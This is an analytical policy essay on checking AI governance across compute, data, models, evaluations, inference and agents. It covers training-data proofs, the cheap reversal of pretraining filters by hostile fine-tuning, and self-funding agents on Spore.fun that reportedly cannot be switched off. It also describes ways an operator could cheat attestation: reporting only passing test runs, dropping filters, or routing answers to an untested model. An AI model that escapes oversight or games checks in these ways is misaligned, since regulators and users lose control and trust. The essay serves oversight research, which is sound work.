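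A valid credential doesn't protect an agent from bad instructions. A customer could write "the manager has approved a £50 refund" in a complaint, and the agent might believe it and request the refund. The payment company would see a genuine agent making a permitted request. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* relays one explanation for such mistakes: a model receives tool descriptions and user instructions as the same kind of text, though they matter differently for security.

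One objection to agent credentials is that they could be used to track people. If a person's agent used the same identifier with a clinic, a debt adviser and a trade union, those organisations, or a government with access to their logs, could combine the records. A service that checks for cancelled credentials may also reveal to the issuer where the agent is at each moment. Public registries such as ERC-8004 add to the problem because anyone can read them and entries are hard to erase.

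Designers can reduce this tracking. An agent can use a different identifier for each service, and services can download the whole list of cancelled credentials instead of asking about one at a time. A zero-knowledge proof could show that an agent has a registered owner without naming the owner. But to investigate a crime, somebody must be able to connect the identifier to a person, and whoever can do that could also misuse the power. Lawmakers could require a court order to make that connection, and could let agents that only read public pages stay anonymous. The Medicare portal was open to the public, so that exemption might have covered OpenAI's agent until it started looking for files that the portal didn't offer.

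## The case for rules on data

Developers send out crawlers, which copy public web pages in bulk, and train models on the copies. Advocates of rules on data point out that most of this material belongs to somebody. A novelist owns the copyright in her novel, and a patient has legal rights over his medical records. Both have a reason to find out whether a developer used their material, and can go to a court or regulator themselves. No other layer of the AI stack has so many potential enforcers who don't depend on the operator.

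Data also exists before the model does, so an inspector can object to a dataset before training and the developer can leave it out. When a tester finds a dangerous ability after training, the developer has to try to remove it, which rarely works for long. Leaving dangerous material out of training also makes it harder for other people to turn the model dangerous, though how much harder depends on how easily they can get the missing data.

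### What developers must publish

The EU requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model there, including an open one, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary covers. The developer names the large public datasets it used, describes its crawlers and lists the web domains that supplied the most content. It also discloses any use of its customers' data or of text from other models. It doesn't have to list individual works or reveal the mix of sources, and it gives the total size of the training data only as one of three broad ranges.

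The list covers the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. A developer that scraped a million domains would list 100,000. A newspaper that finds its domain there knows that the developer admits using its site, but not which articles it used. A poet whose website isn't listed can't tell whether it was scraped, because it could be among the other 900,000. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted domains, but they don't have to. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) criticised the template for demanding too little detail. The Commission defends the template by saying that more detail would expose trade secrets.

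The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and seek a fine if it hasn't. It doesn't check whether the developer used a particular work. The summary therefore helps copyright owners investigate, but it is still the developer's own account.

Many developers were slow to publish even that. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) graded five summaries and passed four, but found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. On 7 August, five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Trinity College Dublin research group AIAL, counted 39. The threat of fines probably explains some of the increase. Later that month, the AI Office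 sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. A novelist learns little from being told that a dataset includes copyrighted works, because almost any large collection of web pages does. The law doesn't provide for anyone to check the summaries.

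### Copyright and privacy claims

In the EU, copyright owners can opt out of having their work mined for commercial AI training, and model developers must have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs, as Music Business Worldwide's *The EU AI Act’s rules on AI content labeling and training* (2026) explains. A newspaper can check part of this itself. Its server logs every visit, so if a developer's crawler keeps collecting articles after the newspaper opts out, those visits appear in a record that the developer can't edit. But the log won't identify a crawler that uses a false name, or show that the developer got the articles from someone else's collection.

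A lawsuit can uncover more because a court can order the developer to hand over internal records. Authors who sued Anthropic in 2024 established that it had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. The judge ruled in June 2025 that training on the authors' books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies wasn't. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to destroy any models.

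Privacy law lets people ask what a company holds about them, but the company may not know. Britain's data protection regulator spent two years examining leading developers and found that many didn't sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal information, according to the National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. Developers also struggled to find one person's details in a very large dataset.

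In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that copyright still applies to what a model generates, and that training isn't necessarily the most effective point to protect creators. Outputs are easier to check, since anyone can compare a generated song with the original. But a rule on outputs doesn't help an illustrator whose pictures were used to train a competing product that never copies any of them closely.

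### Records of origin and tests on finished models

A signed record of origin could show where each file in a dataset came from. Under C2PA, a standard that camera makers and software companies use, a device or program attaches a signed record of who made the file and how they edited it, along with a hash of the content. But a screenshot doesn't carry the record, and most text on the web never had one. A valid record also doesn't show that the developer had permission to use the file, or that any model was trained on it.

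Someone who has only the finished model can try a membership test, which estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they trained on than to new text. But they also assign a high probability to clichés and widely quoted passages, whether or not they trained on that copy. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tried several such tests on models whose training data was public, and most did little better than guessing. A large model may train on each text only once, among billions of others, so each text has little effect on it. Some tests had seemed to work only because the texts from outside the training data were newer, and the tests were detecting that difference in date.

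Copyright owners can get better evidence that a model trained on their work if they mark the work in advance. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings of characters, hides one on its website and keeps the other 999 secret. It later measures the probability a model assigns to each string. If the model never trained on the website, the string hidden there has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the highest probability. Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities needed for this test. A low probability also doesn't prove that the model never trained on the website, because the developer may have removed the string while cleaning the data, or the model may not have memorised it.

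### Proof of training data

A cooperative developer can give an auditor much more to work with. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term "proof of training data" for a procedure that shows which data produced a set of weights. Theirs works like this:

1. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, adds a number of its own choice and hashes the combined list. The result is a seed that determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data.
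2. The developer trains the model, saves checkpoints along the way, and gives the auditor the data, code and checkpoints.
3. The auditor recalculates the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order follow from it.
4. For each interval between checkpoints, the auditor picks 1 per cent of the items and compares how well the model predicts them before and after.
5. The auditor re-runs any interval that looks suspicious.

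Changing one letter in the dataset would change the seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. This stops the developer from inventing an innocent-looking dataset later to fit weights it already has.

Step 4 works because a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. The auditor measures memorisation as the model's average error on text kept out of training, minus its error on a given item. Suppose the average error is 3.2 both before and after an interval, while the error on one item falls from 3.2 to 3.0. Memorisation of that item has risen from 0 to 0.2. If many of the sampled items show no such rise, the developer probably didn't train on them. Apart from the re-runs, the new tests require about 1.3 per cent of the computation used for training.

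Choi and colleagues simulated several false claims on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens and divided the run into 18 intervals.

| What the developer did | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joined two runs, hiding the early data of the second | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the data declared before it |
| Invented checkpoints by blending the weights of two real ones | The checkpoints hadn't memorised the data declared for them |
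| Skipped part of the declared data | Too few of the sampled items showed a rise in memorisation |
| Secretly added data to one interval | An unusually large change in the weights, and a different result when the auditor re-ran the interval |

The memorisation test can't detect added data, because the auditor doesn't know which texts to test. Re-running an interval detects it, but a developer who added a modest amount to a few intervals would probably escape detection. Choi and colleagues concede that their method can't yet detect copyright violations for this reason. In their experiment, a novel of 100,000 tokens would have filled a fifth of one batch, and the run had 18,000 batches.

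Later methods keep more detailed records. The tape in *Training Witnesses* covers every update, so to hide an extra batch, a developer would have to disguise it as part of a declared one, and the auditor would have to replay that update to notice. Zero-knowledge proofs could cover the whole run, but they are still far too slow. Kaizen, a system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one update of a model with 10 million weights. At that speed, 18,000 updates would take more than six months, and GPT-2 is 12 times larger than that model.

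### Leaving hazardous text out

A ban on certain training data improves safety only if it leaves the model ignorant of what that data covers. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models on 550 billion tokens with and without a filter that removed text about biological weapons. As a stand-in for knowledge of weapons, they measured knowledge of related biology that is harmless in itself.

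The researchers first had a language model extract telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents. A strict filter then removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the main dataset and 9.36 per cent of a smaller one used at the end of training. In a less strict version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the smaller dataset, and the filter removed only 4.96 per cent of it. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

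The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions also fell, though circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training, lowered those scores slightly further. Scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading held up overall. Further training on harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

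However, the 10,000 steps of hostile training that the filter withstood are cheap to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting the text could cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues report that the collection they used for the attack, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make.

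Maiwald and colleagues also removed viral proteins from the training data of protein sequence models. For their largest model, with 3 billion weights, $47 to $79 of further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost ability. Those sequences came from a public database. Filtering therefore protects most when the missing material is scarce, and much less when anyone can download it.

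Filtering seems to have a greater effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about a thirtieth. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend with proteins, but leading models are hundreds of times larger than any in these experiments.

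A filtered model can still use information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract, so an agent with a search tool could look up what its model never learned. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using supplied text this way, but no combination of defences withstood both hostile training and supplied text. The EU's summary doesn't have to cover material that a model looks up while in use, unless the model also learns from it.

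Developers rarely give enough detail for outsiders to judge their filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal details from the training data but gives no quantities. If the weights are open, outsiders can at least test how much of the filtered information the model can still produce and how easily further training restores the rest.

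### Data with rules set by its contributors

Contributors can also agree on rules before any developer gets their data. Garrido-Merchán describes data trusts, in which a trustee manages pooled data for the people it concerns, and data cooperatives, which their members own, as in a credit union. Some Indigenous communities claim collective control over data about them.

In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days for Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, which used the recordings to build speech recognition software. Its licence allows others to use the data only in ways that benefit Māori. Te Hiku enforces this mainly by keeping the recordings itself and deciding who gets access. This keeps the data from companies it turns down, but it has to rely on the licence to stop misuse by those it approves.

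Te Hiku can't control Māori speech that is already on the internet. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model released in 2022, on more than 1,300 hours of online audio labelled as Māori.

### Proving that nothing else was used

To show that a developer had used its recordings, Te Hiku would need only one good piece of evidence, such as a copy of its files in the developer's records. A developer that wanted to prove it had used only licensed recordings would have to account for every batch of the training run. It would also have to account for any earlier model that supplied starting weights or generated training text, because forbidden material could have influenced that model. Finally, it would have to show that the model it declared was the one it put on sale.

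An auditor can therefore check a requirement to include certain data, such as examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, much more easily than a ban. The auditor can rule out large additions of banned data to a declared training run, but could still miss a single book.

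## One checker or many: plural governance, a single authority, and rules on companies

A novelist, a regulator and an accounting firm could all search a developer's records for that book, but they have different powers and reasons to search hard. Some researchers want many such checkers for AI, some want one strong authority, and others would put duties on the company that builds the system, whichever layer the problem is in.

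### Many overlapping authorities

The case for many checkers draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had run under their own rules, some for centuries. These were counterexamples to the view that a shared resource needs an owner or a government to police it. Many readers had drawn that conclusion from the biologist Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gets the full benefit of an extra cow but bears only part of the damage.

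Ostrom favoured polycentric governance, in which several authorities overlap and none is in charge of everything. Farmers along one canal might appoint a guard, an association of canals might divide up the river, and a court might hear disputes. If the guard takes bribes, the farmers downstream will notice they are short of water. Ostrom also found eight principles that long-lasting arrangements tend to share. One is that the people who monitor a resource should be its users or answer to them. Another is that penalties should fit the offence, so that a first small breach doesn't lead to expulsion.

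Garrido-Merchán rated how far existing institutions apply each of Ostrom's eight principles to each of five layers of AI (data, compute, models, evaluation and energy), making 40 ratings in all. Data rated highest, thanks to trusts and cooperatives, while graduated penalties and the energy layer rated lowest. For example, hospitals can train a shared model without pooling their patients' records, but if one of them sends corrupted updates, the others have no penalty short of expelling it. Compute is the hardest layer to share, because whoever holds the chips can easily measure their use and shut people out. Europe and the United States have set up public computing programmes for researchers, but officials, not users, decide who gets time on the machines. The ratings are Garrido-Merchán's own reading of the literature.

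A companion paper, *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (Garrido Merchán, 2026), concedes that powerful interests can capture any of these authorities. It argues that when there are several, the others can notice and object if one is captured, whereas a single authority judges its own conduct.

*Collective Governance for AI*, from Metagov, a community of researchers who study online self-government, is more practical. It divides AI into layers, from model design to public policy, and lists ways ordinary groups could influence each one. Its examples include Apertus (an open model from Swiss public institutions), AI services on cooperatively owned servers, and the agreement on AI that ended the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike. Most of its suggestions are about who should own or steer AI, and only a few, such as tracing where training data came from, would help an outsider check whether someone had followed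 a rule.

Nathan Schneider, who started and edited the Metagov report, admits in *Constitutional agents for online governance* that software for running online communities democratically hasn't caught on as he had hoped. Groups that vote through blockchain programs have suffered from hacking and from members who exploit the rules. At Social.coop, a social media server that its members govern, the technical team sometimes carries out the members' decisions slowly or not at all. Members who can vote on a rule still need a way to check whether the people with administrative access followed it.

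### Stanger's four promises

Allison Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, argues that the largest developers hold too many kinds of power at once. The same company trains the model, owns the machines it runs on and can rewrite the rules for using it. Her essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* doesn't rank the layers of the stack. It sets out four promises that a better system would keep across all of them:

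- Tiering: people prove who and where they are before they can use the most dangerous capabilities, and everyone can use the rest.
- Privacy: operators prove what their machines are running but can't read what users do on them.
- Federation: local institutions run their own systems and connect them through open standards, so no company controls the whole.
- Portability: users can take their history with an AI system to another provider, as they can with a phone number.

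Privacy promises depend most directly on verification. Stanger's example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the software its servers run, and the phone sends a request only to a server that can attest to running a published version. Outside researchers can inspect that software, though they still have to trust Apple's hardware.

For federation, Stanger proposes small systems called Kami. She takes the concept from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of Oxford. A county historical society might run one on its deeds and old newspapers. Every answer would cite the box and folder, and residents could correct mistakes. The system would shut down after three years unless the society's board voted to renew it. Stanger would start with 100 to 150 institutions, mainly public libraries.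 This would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years.

Her main evidence comes from Taiwan, where the government asked 447 randomly selected citizens in 2024 how platforms should deal with fraudulent deepfake advertisements. Support for compulsory transparency about algorithms fell by 27.5 points as participants discussed the trade-offs, while almost nine in ten backed making platforms detect and label AI-generated content. New legislation reflected their concerns within months. This is good evidence that ordinary people can help choose a rule, but it doesn't show that they can check whether a platform follows it. A library could verify its own Kami's citations, because it has the boxes, but it couldn't find out what a large developer was training.

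### One strong authority

Supporters of a single authority worry that a developer will take its model to whichever checker is most lenient. Banks did something similar before the 2008 financial crisis, when they chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities.

Suppose five testers each wrongly approve 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly reject 10 per cent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

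| Rule for release | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| A single tester decides | 20% | 10% |
| Any one approval out of five is enough | 67% | 0.001% |
| At least three of the five must approve | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| All five must approve | 0.03% | 41% |

Extra testers therefore make things worse if the developer needs only one approval, and better on both counts if it needs a majority. The benefit shrinks if the testers make the same mistakes. For example, if all five used the same questions and a model recognised them as a test, they would be little better than one tester.

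Supporters also worry about secrecy, because every additional inspector who handles a model's weights could leak them, just as every additional cloud partner with a copy gives thieves another target. But most checkers don't need the weights. A regulator could give one or two inspectors full access and send dozens of other organisations only the hashes, which are useless to a thief.

In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants one enforceable federal framework. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments, and that no outside standard stopped them. ARI (2026) counts three states with laws on developers' safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state and international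 rules largely agree on developers' safety duties but differ on what to govern. Deadlines for reporting incidents also vary. New York's law gives developers 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is.

According to Stanger, the federal government already reviews some models under an executive order of 2 June 2026. Developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to models that the National Security Agency selects. The agency's selection tests are classified, so outsiders can't judge whether it treats companies equally or tests the right things.

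Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a more open arrangement in July 2026. Developers would submit models to a national standards body, which would test them for hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Models would eventually have to pass these tests before release in the United States. He modelled the body on FINRA, which the American securities industry funds to regulate its own brokers.

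Stanger objects that an industry can't be trusted to oversee itself. Facebook set up an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its content decisions and funded it with more than $200 million. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting the board. But FINRA is stronger than this comparison suggests, because most American brokers must belong to it, it can expel them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. Stanger's other objection, which applies even to a strict regulator, is that a model could pass every test while its users had no way to leave or to check what was running.

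Three of OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most advanced AI projects might eventually need an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In some regions, the IAEA works alongside other nuclear inspectors. Brazil and Argentina have a joint agency that inspects sites in both countries, and the EU has its own inspectors. The IAEA and these regional bodies can compare their findings.

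### Duties on the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that lawmakers have been regulating the wrong thing. They propose laws that apply to companies based on their characteristics, such as high spending on AI research, and that cover all of those companies' risky activities.

Their main argument is that technical targets change. A 2024 California bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI introduced o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

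Even counting the training operations is difficult. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include computation used to generate synthetic training data or used in failed training runs. If two states decided differently, the same model could be regulated in one and not the other. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would not require this count, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

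Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, for example, or hire a saboteur. Lawmakers could try to regulate dangerous training methods directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that describing them in a law might reveal the secrets.

They compare AI companies to banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas they can approve drugs one at a time because a drug generally stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. An AI company could similarly report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in its models, including those still in training, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

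Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. Outside auditors and tax authorities, among others, already examine a company's spending, though the company would have to report AI research separately. To stop a company from splitting the work among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion, the law could treat companies under common control as one, as banking law already does. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious anyway, since they count only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

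They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers. They concede that their approach might then be inadequate, and they offer no good way to regulate everyone else.

Putting the duty on a company establishes who must answer for a breach, but regulators still need evidence of whether one occurred. To check a developer's report that it has found no dangerous new abilities, a regulator has to test the models, read the logs or count the chips. A law can also combine company and model criteria, as Illinois does by covering companies with high revenue that have trained a very large model.

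### Who can check each layer now

The value of plural checking depends on how many checkers actually exist. The table shows the number of parties that can already check something and don't work for the operator.

| Layer | Independent checkers today | What they can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | About three for location: BIS (exporters' records), Nvidia (tracking software) and investigators such as C4ADS (trade data) | What the chips are computing |
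| Weights | Open model: anyone. Closed model: none without the developer's consent | That no other copies exist |
| Data | Crawling: any website with server logs. Contents of the dataset: a court, if somebody sues | That the developer used nothing else |
| Evaluations | Basic tests: any customer. Deeper tests: the European Commission by law, and METR or Apollo Research by agreement | Abilities the model hides, and models nobody declared |
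| Inference | Open model: anyone with the weights. Closed model: none, apart from weak statistical tests | Which closed model answered |
| Agent identity | Any service that receives a signed request, such as a website behind Cloudflare | Who runs an unsigned agent |
| Memory | Usually none, though users can ask for a copy of their data | That the copy is complete |

Many parties can check what an operator sends outside the company, such as a published file, an answer or a request to another company's website, but few can check evidence that stays inside. Checking by many parties therefore fits the upper layers better than the lower ones, although the number of possible checkers can also vary within a layer, as it does between open and closed weights.

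Garrido-Merchán rates monitoring of compute and models as fairly mature, partly because computation is easy to measure. The table is less encouraging because it shows who can do the measuring, and for chip use that is mainly the chips' owner. Garrido-Merchán also cites a transparency index on which developers scored worst for disclosing the data, labour and computing power behind their models, which is where outsiders most need transparency. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* lists three things people need before they can challenge decisions about AI: independent information, the ability to organise and a separation of powers.

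The count also overstates how independent some checkers are. METR and Apollo Research are separate organisations, but a developer that disliked their findings could stop inviting both. Nvidia profits from the chips it tracks, and everyone who used those chips' attestations would rely on Nvidia's keys.

### When there is nobody to address

Spreading control won't necessarily make AI easier to govern. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) describe a "governance vacuum" that can develop when no single person or company controls a system. They divide it into an accountability gap, where regulators can't find anyone to address a rule to, and an incapacitation gap, where they find the right person but that person can't change the system.

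An anonymous developer could create such a system from parts that already exist:

1. The developer downloads an open model, whose original maker can't recall it.
2. Strangers around the world help to train it. Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights this way, and another group trained one with 72 billion.
3. The model runs on chips rented through an open market such as Akash, inside a sealed environment that hides it from the owner of the machine.
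4. The developer copies and modifies free software that gives the model its instructions and tools.
5. A cryptocurrency address is the only identity the agent has.
6. The agent controls its own money, and a blockchain program that nobody can edit carries out its rules.

A system can escape control without being fully decentralized at every layer. Hu and Rong's main example is Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents issue their own digital tokens, pay for their own computing and create new agents when their tokens become valuable enough. It has produced five generations of agents. According to Hu and Rong, even the people who launched it can't inspect the agents, seize their funds or switch them off. Sealed computing environments, which let auditors test secret models, can also be used to block all auditing.

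They illustrate the incapacitation gap with Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide who paid whom. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the program kept running. That November, an American appeals court ruled that because nobody can own the parts of the program that can't be changed, the US Treasury couldn't impose sanctions on them. Use of Tornado Cash had still fallen sharply under the sanctions because the companies that connect people to it complied.

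Hu and Rong conclude that governments should turn to the people who build what these agents depend on, such as the makers of sealed environments and the maintainers of blockchains. Their example is ERC-8183, a draft standard for paying agents through a blockchain. A customer deposits the fee, the agent delivers the work, and a program releases the money only after an evaluator approves the work. An agent that skips the evaluation doesn't get paid, so nobody has to find and punish its owner. But the rule applies only to agents that use the standard, and an agent can move to a more permissive blockchain. The people who write such standards may also not be accountable to voters, so Hu and Rong want their decisions to be open to challenge and revision.

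### One owner, many checkers

Supporters of plural governance can accept much of this argument, because several parties can check something without sharing ownership of it. A company's auditors, lenders and tax inspectors all examine its accounts without owning or running it, and the directors are still responsible if the accounts are false.

The web already has a system like this. Browsers use digital certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and a few companies issue most of them. Browsers such as Chrome require new certificates to appear in public logs run by at least two different organisations, and anyone can search the logs. In 2015, Google discovered from the logs that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. The logs allowed Google to catch the mistake without controlling Symantec's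 certificate business, and prevented Symantec from quietly removing the evidence.

An AI company could publish the hash of every model it serves in similar logs, and customers' software could reject any answer that lacked an attestation matching a log entry. Testers, journalists and foreign regulators could all see when the company changed its model, without having the weights.

Garrido Merchán makes a related proposal to separate who pays for a system from who controls it. If this were applied to audits, developers could pay into a common fund and a separate body could choose the auditors, so no developer could replace an auditor it disliked. Garrido Merchán concedes in the same paper that a dominant supplier can still get its way by threatening to withdraw, and that there may currently be no substitute for the leading chip factories.

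Plural checking also needs someone with the power to act on what the checkers find. Browser makers could punish Symantec because its certificates were worthless unless browsers accepted them. Few customers have that much power over a leading AI developer, so a government would probably have to make the developer open its records and penalise it for any breach the checkers found. The agents on Spore.fun may have no owner to penalise, but the exchanges that convert their tokens into ordinary money can still refuse to deal with them, as companies did with Tornado Cash.

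## Do the checks hold when the operator wants to cheat?

An exchange or payment company can reject an AI system that lacks the right credentials, but only if it can detect forgeries. Advocates of the different layers disagree about whether it can. Those who would start with the running service or with agents rely on records and signatures that companies can largely produce today. Those who would start with chips reply that a dishonest operator controls the machines that produce those records.

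A simple rule is enough to test both views: nobody may offer a model to the public before it passes a certain test, T.

### One rule and four signatures

Suppose an online shop's refund agent uses a model that this rule covers, and the payment company wants to know that the model passed T. Four records would connect a refund to the test:

1. The evaluator signs a statement containing the hash of the model's weights, the version of T and the result.
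2. The service that runs the model attests that it has loaded weights with that hash.
3. The agent's credential names that service.
4. The log records the refund, along with the credential and the attestation.

The payment company could then trace a £30 refund back to a particular file and test result. But a valid signature shows only that someone used the right key, so the company also has to trust somebody at each step.

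At the first step, it has to trust the evaluator to have run T properly and reported every result. A model that fails T nine times in ten has an 88 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts, and the evaluator could report only a pass, with a genuine signature. Evaluators could prevent this by announcing each attempt in a public log before it starts. The log would also establish when the test was run, which matters because the rule says "before". Without it, an evaluator could run the test in July and write "May" on the report.

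Providers don't yet sign their test reports at all, so a dishonest developer could test one model and put another's name on the report.

At the second step, the payment company has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose key signs the attestation, and the people who wrote the software that calculates the hash. The service could truthfully attest that it is running the tested weights but leave off the safety filter that the evaluator had switched on during the test. The hash would still match, so nobody would notice unless the attestation also covered the filter. Someone who had obtained the chip's key could also sign an attestation for weights that the service wasn't running.

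The third step depends on the shop, which issues the credential. The shop's agent could send a trivial question to the approved service and then follow the advice of a cheaper, untested model. Signatures on each tool call would make this harder. Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning, and Google's signatures also cover tool calls. Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request in a conversation if a required signature is missing. But the payment company can't check these signatures.

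At the last step, the payment company has to trust the operator to record everything, because even a hash-chained log doesn't show what the operator left out. Receipts would reveal a refund missing from the log, but if the operator left out a conversation in which the model gave a customer dangerous advice, probably nobody would find out unless the customer complained.

*A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Cansiz and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting such evidence in one place. A program called a policy engine would check the signatures and attestations and issue a permission. The "guardian" of a model or dataset would then check only that the permission came from the right issuer. This would let a regulator replace T with a stricter test without reprogramming every guardian. But anyone who took over the policy engine could approve an untested model,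 and every guardian that relied on the engine would accept it. Kassem and colleagues therefore want the engine to keep an audit trail and be able to show that it applies the policies as written.

Even if all four records are true, they don't show that every model on the market has such records. That gap is manageable for this rule because a company can't offer a model to the public in secret. A regulator can open an account, ask for the attestation and treat its absence as a breach. This check doesn't work for a model that a company uses only internally or that a government runs for its army.

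### Who is cheating?

In a survey of inference, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms against 12 kinds of adversary, each combining one of four roles with one of three levels of resources. The four roles are the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, who runs it or builds it into a product; the user, who sends requests; and the fine-tuner, who retrains the model or builds new software around it. Each rating is adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable, and Ansari chooses the more cautious one when in doubt. When companies have built different versions of a mechanism, Ansari generally rates the strongest, since a regulator could require that one.

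Each entry below gives the number of adequate, partial and inadequate mechanisms, in that order. The rest of the 20 don't apply.

| Adversary | Few resources | Moderate resources | A state's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 / 4 / 0 | 0 / 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 5 |
| Deployer | 9 / 7 / 4 | 2 / 10 / 8 | 0 / 3 / 17 |
| User | 13 / 2 / 1 | 6 / 9 / 1 | 3 / 10 / 3 |
| Fine-tuner | 1 / 8 / 0 | 2 / 7 / 2 | 1 / 3 / 7 |

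The mechanisms do best against users because companies built many of them to control their own customers. Three remain adequate even against a user with a state's resources: token counts, counts of reasoning and cached tokens, and signed tool calls. All three produce records, so they might help a provider work out what a foreign intelligence service had done with its account, but they wouldn't prevent it.

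The deployer's row is the most relevant one for an operator who wants to cheat. Against a deployer with few resources, nine mechanisms are adequate, including all seven that enforce rules, such as filters and suspension. They work as long as the deployer rents its model from a large provider, because the deployer can't remove the provider's controls. A deployer with moderate resources may be able to run a model on its own machines. In that case, only attestation and signed tool calls are still adequate, because both depend on keys that the deployer doesn't hold.

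No mechanism is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. Attestation and signed tool calls drop to partial because a state might compromise the systems that protect the keys, and because providers don't yet offer attestation with their ordinary services. Ansari also considers rate limits partial, because a deployer still has to use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That rating seems generous, since a state with enough data centres of its own doesn't need a commercial platform.

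A fine-tuner can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but can't retrain a separate filter on the provider's server or lift a suspension. Ansari's ratings mostly don't count these external controls, so they may understate how well a commercial platform can deal with fine-tuners. Ansari probably rates reports of capability tests too highly. They are the only mechanism rated adequate against a fine-tuner with a state's resources, because a new test should reveal that the model has changed. Ansari marks this rating for reconsideration, since such a fine-tuner could skip the test or submit a different model.

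A few ratings also contradict one another. Attestation is rated partial against a deployer with few resources but adequate against one with moderate resources, and token counts rise from inadequate to partial. A richer deployer can do anything a poorer one can, so a mechanism can't work better against the richer one. The overall pattern doesn't depend on these entries. Of the 60 ratings in the deployer's row, only 11 are adequate, and nine of those are for the weakest deployers.

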